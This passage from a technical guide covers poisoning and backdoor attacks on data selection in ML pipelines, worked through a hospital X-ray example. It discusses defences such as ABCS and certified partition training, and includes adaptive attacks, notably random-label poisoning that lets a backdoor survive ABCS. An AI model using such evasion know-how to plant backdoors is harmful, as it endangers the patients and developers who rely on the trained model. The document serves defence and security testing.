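A selector can also reject poison if its score ranks poison low. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* proposes a defence, ABCS, based on the observation that models usually learn a backdoor quickly. A trigger is a simple, repeated pattern, so the model's predictions soon become confident on every image that contains it. Ordinary images vary more, and predictions on many of them stay uncertain for longer. ABCS therefore keeps the images with the highest uncertainty over the course of training.

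A single measurement isn't reliable, because the model is confident about nearly everything by the end of training. ABCS averages over many epochs instead:

CENT(x) = (1/T) Σ Hₜ(x), summed over epochs t = 1 to T

where Hₜ(x) is the entropy of the model's prediction for x in epoch t, rescaled so that the values in each epoch run from 0 to 1. The method works as follows:

1. Train on the whole dataset for 10 epochs, and use the average entropy of correctly classified images to decide how many images to keep.
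2. Train for 40 more epochs. In each one, push the model towards less confident answers on the images it already finds uncertain, which widens their gap from the poison, and then record every image's entropy.
3. Keep the images with the highest average and train a new model on them from scratch.

The main experiments on CIFAR-10 used eight backdoor attacks, with poison making up 5% of the training data. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time. With ABCS, they succeeded 1.8% of the time on average and 5.7% at worst, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 94.4%. With the best of five earlier defences, the attacks succeeded 15.3% of the time on average. ABCS kept about 55% of the images, and poison made up at most 0.54% of those it kept. Because the final model trains on fewer images, the whole procedure took about as long as normal training.

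The choice of score affects whether selection works as a defence. The paper also tested k-Center Greedy against one of the attacks, but it was unsuitable as a defence because a selection that covers the whole dataset is likely to include some of the poisoned data.

ABCS has been tested against several attackers who knew how it worked. Some poisoned the most uncertain images or released a reduced dataset. Another started by poisoning half the images, then repeatedly restored those the model learned most easily until only 5% were poisoned. Attack success after the defence stayed below 4%. The most effective attack gave some of the poisoned images random labels, which made the trigger harder to learn. The table shows the results for IAB, an attack that generates a different trigger for each image.

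| Poisoned images with random labels | Attack success without defence | Attack success with ABCS |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least 95% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 98.8% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 89.5% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 71.3% | 30.0% |

Random labels weaken the backdoor but help it survive selection. An attacker who expects ABCS would accept the weaker backdoor, since a 30% success rate is much better than 1.2%. Clean-label attackers can't use random labels because they don't control the labels. The paper offers no theoretical guarantee, so a better way to slow the model's learning could defeat the defence.

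ABCS and uncertainty-based active learning both keep the examples that a model finds hard. ALA deliberately makes its images look uncertain, so its poison might also survive ABCS. However, ALA raises uncertainty before the model has trained on the images, while ABCS also measures it during training, when the model may quickly learn the trigger. Running ABCS on data poisoned by ALA would show whether the poison survives. Using ABCS as a defence could make the hospital lose almost half the scans its radiologists had labelled, mostly from clinics that send clear, typical cases.

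Muhamed and colleagues warn that defences tested only on poison chosen at random or by influence scores have been tested against an attacker "operating far below capability". Their search for sets of poison that work well together needed only about 500 trial results, and neither CONCERT nor ABCS has been tested against a search like it.

### Training with a guarantee

Some training methods come with a proof that a limited number of poisoned records can't change a prediction. Deep partition aggregation, for example, divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Each poisoned record can affect only one part, and therefore only one vote.

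Suppose the hospital trains 50 models, and 34 correctly classify a scan as pneumonia while 16 classify it as normal. Each poisoned record can change at most one model's vote. Any eight poisoned records could at worst reduce the vote to 26 against 24, so the majority is guaranteed to remain correct.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) states that, for this to work, the part a record goes into must not depend on the value of any other record that an attacker could have poisoned. Ranking the whole pool first can break the guarantee. If a poisoned record enters the top 1,500, it pushes out an honest record that might have gone to a different part, so one poisoned record can change two votes. The hospital's guarantee then covers only four records. The guarantee may disappear if the selector scores records by how much they differ from each other, because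 one new record could change many other scores.

The hospital can avoid this by first assigning each record to a part using only that record's content, then running a separate selector within each part. A poisoned record can then push out other records only in its own part, so it affects only one vote. This requires that the selectors don't share a scoring model trained on the suppliers' data, so in active learning each part would need its own scoring model.

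Dividing the data also leaves each model with little training data. If the hospital has 500 labelled scans, 50 models get ten scans each. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) found that fewer parts can be enough when the defender calculates the guarantee using knowledge of the individual models. In some cases, 10 parts gave a stronger guarantee than 1,000. These results cover attacks that change labels, but not clean-label attacks. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) addresses backdoors.

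Another approach limits the effect of poison on each training step. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a method of combining gradients that provably limits how far corrupted ones can shift the result. In experiments, the method stopped many existing poisoning attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. Such guarantees generally assume that the corrupted share of the data stays below a threshold, but selection can raise that share. In the enrichment example, poison is 1% of the pool but could be 100/1,500, or 6.7%, of the training data. Developers should therefore calculate the guarantee from m/k, the worst possible share after selection, rather than m/N, the share in the pool.

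A guarantee against a few poisoned records also limits how much a few clean records can influence the model. If only ten of the hospital's scans show a rare fracture, at most ten of the 50 models were trained on one, and the remaining 40 or more can outvote them.

### Which suppliers pay

| Defence | Attack goal it addresses | What it needs | Honest suppliers it may penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a random part of the pool | Getting data in | A draw after submissions close | Those with a few very valuable records |
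| Filling part of the budget at random | Keeping data out | A draw the attacker can't predict | Those whose good records lose places to average ones |
| Supplier audit | Getting data in | Reliable supplier identities | Those with unusually useful data |
| Two selectors in agreement | Getting data in | A second selector that ranks the poison low | Those whose data only one selector values |
| Mixed acquisition functions | Keeping data out; getting data in one label at a time | An attacker who can't satisfy every rule | Those whose data suits one rule |
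| Batch checks | Getting data in | A shared feature the check can detect | Those with unusual equipment or patients |
| Anti-backdoor coreset | Getting a backdoor in | Poison that the model learns quickly | Those with easy, typical data |
| Training with a guarantee | Getting data in (limits the harm) | A known limit on the amount of poison | Those with rare cases |

Attacks on payments and private reference data need other defences, such as truthful valuation rules and differential privacy.

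Several of these defences put the same honest suppliers at a disadvantage. A clinic that specialises in a rare lung disease may send scans that are difficult for the model, form a distinct group and are unavailable from any other clinic. The audit could flag the clinic, the batch check could flag its scans, and the few scans selected could have too little influence to change a vote among 50 models. If the hospital used all three defences and automatically rejected whatever they flagged, it could lose some of the data it most needs. Radiologists already look at every scan selected for labelling, so the hospital could ask them to review the flagged scans first and reject only those with evidence of tampering.

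## Selection in a security analysis

A security analysis starts by listing the selectors, because a developer can defend only the ones they know about. Bitton and colleagues distinguish a research pipeline, in which a data scientist runs each step by hand, from a production pipeline, in which software runs the steps and retrains the model on fresh data. The list should cover the selectors in the production pipeline, because a script may make choices there that a person used to make by looking at the data.

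The hospital knows that it selects scans for labelling, testing, payment, repair and retraining. It probably has informal selectors too. A technician at a clinic decides which scans to upload, a script drops files it can't open, and an engineer's database query leaves out scans from before a certain date. Each affects which scans the hospital can use, even though none has a budget or a score.

Counting the scans after each step will reveal most selectors. In a hypothetical month, the clinics submit 10,000 scans, of which 9,700 remain after the file check and 9,400 after software removes duplicates. The radiologists receive 500 and reject 20 as unreadable, so 480 enter training. The count falls four times, so there are at least four selectors. Counting misses any step that changes the order or weight of scans without removing them. It also misses choices that clinics make before submitting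 scans, but the hospital can ask each clinic how many scans it took and compare that with how many it sent.

### Who controls each selector

For every selector on the list, the hospital records who supplies the pool, the reference data and the scoring model, and who sees the output.

| Selector | Pool | Reference data | Scoring model | Who sees the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Clinics | None | The current classifier, which learns from the clinics' scans | Radiologists, and clinics if they get a list of accepted scans |
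| Testing | Clinics | None | The current classifier | Engineers and readers of the accuracy report |
| Payment | Clinics | 500 X-rays | Classifiers trained on different groups of clinics | Clinics, through their payments |
| Repair | Staff, through the error log | None | Engineers' judgement | Engineers |
| Retraining alarm | Clinics | Older scans | A drift measure | Staff |
| Choice of public images | Anyone who posts images online | X-rays of patients with a rare disease | A public image network | Anyone, if the hospital publishes the images or the model |
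| File check | Clinics | None | A contractor's script | Clinics, through error messages |

The clinics supply five of the seven pools. In labelling, they also influence the scoring model and may see the output, so the hospital has less control over that selector than it might assume.

The table shows what each party can do alone, but two parties may be able to do more together. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) studies collusion, in which one attacker's results help another, and defines eight roles in a pipeline, from data owner to client. None of these roles is the operator of a selector. The closest is the data provider, who turns raw data into training and test sets.

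The method for predicting collusion still works for selectors. The analyst lists what each attack requires and what it produces, then looks for an attack that produces something another attacker needs and lacks. For example, a clinic that wants its scans labelled may need the hospital's current model. An employee of the company that hosts the model can copy it but can't submit scans. Each might look harmless when analysed separately, but together they have everything the attack requires. If the hospital already gives every clinic a copy of the model, the clinic doesn't need the employee's help.

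Duddu and colleagues tested five combinations on image models, and the results matched their predictions. In one test, attackers tried to work out whether 45% or 55% of the people in a set of training photos were men. They were right 70% of the time with imitation models they trained independently, and at least 98% of the time with models they copied by querying the target. Another combination, which gave attackers reconstructed training images, helped much less. On one dataset, it raised the share of members they could identify at a 1% false positive rate from 1.5% to at most 3.5%.

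The fifth combination paired a poisoner with someone trying to copy the model, and the poison made the copies less accurate. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of the best copies fell from 56% to about 35%, partly because the original model's accuracy had fallen from 62% to 34%. The amount of poison is unclear because the paper lists 0.05% to 0.2% in its text but 5% to 20% in its results.

No test included a selector, so it is unclear whether a copied model would be good enough to use in attacking one. Copies of an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model gave the same answer as the original on up to 90% of images. But Zhi and colleagues' attack on active learning depended on the model's uncertainty, which can differ between two models even when they give the same answer.

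### Outcomes and measurements

The next step is to name the worst result of each kind of error and choose how to measure it. Teams usually report how much a selector saves, and they should report these measurements alongside it.

| Error | Worst outcome for the hospital | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful inclusion | The model calls pneumonia "normal" when a scan contains a planted pattern | Survival rate, enrichment and attack success | The same attack under random selection |
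| Wrongful exclusion | No radiologist sees the scans that a faulty scanner causes the model to misread | Failures missed among rejected scans | Failures missed with a random draw |
| Wrongful credit | An honest clinic loses income and leaves, taking its rare cases with it | Payment after shaping the data, divided by payment before | The change in the model's accuracy |
| Wrongful disclosure | A clinic learns that a particular patient has the rare disease | Share of patients identified at a false positive rate of 1% | 1%, the result of guessing |

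### Testing with an attacker who knows the rule

The test should assume that the attacker knows how the selector works. Duddu and colleagues point out that security researchers normally assume attackers know the defences, and they call an attacker without this knowledge "naïve".

The hospital can begin with a very strong attacker, who has the scoring formula, the current model and last month's cutoff. If the attack works, the testers take away one piece of information at a time. Bitton and colleagues distinguish attackers who see a model's probabilities from those who see only its decision. If the attack fails without the probabilities, the hospital's safety may depend on keeping them private.

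Suppose the hospital's own team adds a pattern to 100 scans and submits them to a copy of the pipeline, with a pool of 10,000 and a budget of 500. These results are invented:

| Scans submitted by the team | Selection | Planted scans labelled | Enrichment | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | Entropy | 0 | – | 1% |
| Pattern, not shaped to the selector | Entropy | 8 | 1.6 | 6% |
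| Pattern, shaped to the selector | Entropy | 60 | 12 | 55% |
| Pattern, shaped to the selector | Random | 5 | 1 | 4% |

The attack succeeds 55% of the time under entropy-based selection and 4% under random selection with the same shaped scans, so the selector contributes 51 percentage points. Without the comparison to random selection, the hospital couldn't tell how much of the 55% came from the selector. If random selection had produced 50%, changing the selector would barely help, and the hospital would need defences against ordinary poisoning. Zhi and colleagues' 94% result was closer to that case, since random selection reached 84%.

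One run of each condition isn't enough. A random draw that contains five planted scans on average will often contain three or seven, and training adds more variation. To save computing time, the team can start by scoring the planted scans, which needs no training, and train models only for the attacks that get more planted scans selected than a random draw would.

Even if none of the 100 planted scans gets through, the true survival rate could be about 3%. At that rate, a clinic that needed 20 scans in the training data could expect to get them in by submitting about 670, fewer than the 2,000 that the average clinic sends each month.

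The random draw also shows how much the selector improves accuracy. If a model trained on the selector's choices is hardly more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen scans, the hospital can switch to random selection and stop defending the selector.

### Finding what the selector missed

To measure wrongful exclusion, the hospital needs labels for some of the scans that the selector rejected. Suppose the radiologists label an extra 50 of these a month, chosen at random, and after four months they find that the model misread six of the 200. That is 3%, or about 285 missed errors among the 9,500 scans rejected each month. With so few labels, the true figure could be anywhere from about 100 to 600. Errors spread across six scanners would suggest an ordinary weakness, but if all six came from one scanner, the hospital would have reason to label more of that scanner's scans.

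A small audit can easily miss a rare group, so it helps to know which groups would do the most damage if they were missing. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, built a program called SAVAGE that searches for the most harmful errors in a table of data. The user chooses a type of error (missing values, wrong labels or missing records) and limits how many records it can affect. SAVAGE then works as follows:

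1. It starts with patterns that involve a single column, such as age.
2. For each pattern, it tries different values and error rates, reruns the whole pipeline each time and uses the results to decide what to try next.
3. It keeps the most damaging patterns, adds another column to each and repeats the search until the damage stops growing.

SAVAGE's search found problems that random errors didn't reveal. When 10% of the records in a census dataset could have missing values, the worst of 100 random attempts left a model's AUC at 0.85, while SAVAGE reduced it to 0.58, not far above guessing.

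SAVAGE also did more damage than hand-written error patterns. On a diabetes dataset, it hid values for patients with diabetes who had no family history of the disease and at most two pregnancies. The model's F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.81 with a 10% limit and to 0.36 with a 30% limit. None of five hand-written patterns from an earlier benchmark lowered it below 0.86. Part of the difference is that SAVAGE could use the diagnosis to decide which values to hide, while the hand-written patterns did not.

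Zhu and colleagues tested methods for cleaning data, reducing bias and estimating uncertainty, but not data selectors. The hospital could adapt the search by tabulating each scan's clinic, scanner, patient age and diagnosis, then removing groups of scans from the labelled batch to see which removal reduces the model's performance most. If it were the removal of pneumonia patients over 70 scanned on one type of scanner, the radiologists could check more of those scans in the audit. The search would identify a dangerous gap, but it would not show that a supplier could create it.

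Every trial reruns the pipeline, so the search can take a lot of computing time. Zhu and colleagues estimated that searching a dataset of 3.2 million loan records would take 17.8 hours. Searching a 1% sample took less than 20 minutes and found patterns that were also harmful in the full data. An image classifier would take much longer to retrain than the simple models in that test.

### Why stable accuracy isn't enough

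A hospital cannot conclude from stable accuracy that nobody has attacked its selectors. A backdoored model works normally on scans without the trigger, and a clinic can inflate its payment or learn a patient's diagnosis without changing the model.

Even an attack that harms patients may barely affect overall accuracy. Suppose a faulty scanner produces 2% of the scans, and the model's accuracy on them falls from 95% to 70%. Overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. A random test of 500 scans has a standard error of about one point, so the hospital couldn't distinguish this drop from chance. The test would include about ten scans from the faulty scanner. If a selector chose the test scans and ranked that scanner's images low, the test might include none of them.

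The hospital should therefore report accuracy separately for each clinic and scanner, and test for backdoors with planted patterns. A steady average accuracy still helps rule out large, general damage.

### What to log

For each selection, the hospital should log every scan in the pool, including the rejected ones. Each entry should include the supplier, the score, the decision and a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The log should also contain the cutoff, any random seed, and the versions of the scoring model and reference data.

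Staff could then rerun an old selection and see whether one clinic's scans had started to rank unusually high. If the hospital logged only the scans it kept, it couldn't calculate a supplier's survival rate or see whose scans had been displaced. A full log of ten thousand entries a month takes little storage. A developer who filters billions of web pages could log a random sample in detail and keep only totals for the rest.

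Suppliers shouldn't be able to read the log, because its scores can expose patients in a private reference set and its past cutoffs would help a clinic aim for the next one. The hospital also has to decide how long to keep entries about patients whose scans it never used.

### What official guidance covers

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), gives each kind of attack an identifier, but its index has no entry named for data selection, so an analyst has to use the nearest match. Getting backdoored scans labelled fits "clean-label backdoor" (NISTAML.021), and identifying patients in the reference data fits "membership inference" (NISTAML.033). Keeping a faulty scanner's images away from radiologists resembles "evasion" (NISTAML.022), but no entry clearly fits undeserved credit.

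These categories also group together attacks that may need different defences. "Clean-label backdoor" would cover both a clinic that only adds a trigger and a clinic that also shapes its scans to the selector, although only the second might be stopped by changing the selector. The index may change, because NIST announced in June 2025 that Vassilev and colleagues' report has an error on the page where the index begins. NIST describes its guidance as voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, so the hospital has to set its own limit on enrichment or missed failures.

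MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, changes over time. An analyst who searches it for attacks on selection should record the version so that colleagues can repeat the search.

The US National Security Agency and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK give more practical advice in *AI Data Security* (2025). They recommend that organisations trace where data came from, "log the path that data follows through an AI system", and keep a signed, unalterable ledger of changes to the data. Their recommendation on provenance doesn't mention scores, cutoffs or rejected records, so a hospital could reasonably think it had complied by logging only the scans it used.

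The agencies also recommend hashes and digital signatures. A valid signature shows that nobody changed a scan after the clinic signed it, but the clinic could have manipulated the scan before signing it.

The agencies also advise organisations to check data before accepting it and say that "suspicious data should not be stored". Following this advice could create a new selector. If the hospital automatically deleted every scan that a detector flagged, an attacker could try to get another clinic's scans deleted by making them look suspicious. Keeping flagged scans in a separate store until someone reviews them would reduce that risk and preserve the evidence. NSA and its partners also call for verification and validation whenever new data enters a model, which in active learning means after every round of labelling.

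Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding. Zhu and colleagues summarise it as requiring high-risk systems to achieve and maintain appropriate accuracy, robustness and resilience throughout their lifecycle. This would presumably cover a selector that made a diagnostic model unreliable, but less clearly a payment rule that underpays an honest clinic while the model keeps working. The summary also doesn't specify what engineers should measure.

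### When the suppliers are trusted

This much analysis could be wasted effort if the hospital trusts its clinics. They have contracts with the hospital and reputations to protect, and the hospital knows who they are. The work is also substantial, since the planted-scan test would take 12 training runs, three for each of its four conditions.

But a trustworthy clinic can still send bad data, for instance if someone tampers with its scanner software. A scanner fault can also hide scans from the radiologists, so the audit of rejected scans is worth doing even when every supplier is honest. A clinic that the hospital trusts with patients may also shape its data to earn more.

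A light analysis is enough when outsiders can't add to the pool, no payments or private reference data are involved, and a wrong choice is easy to reverse. For this, the hospital would list the selector, record who controls it and check a few rejected items at random. The repair queue qualifies because the hospital's own staff log the errors and the engineers can reorder the queue the following week. Labelling and payment need the full analysis. Repair would need it too if the hospital began accepting error reports directly from the clinics, because outsiders could then add to the pool.
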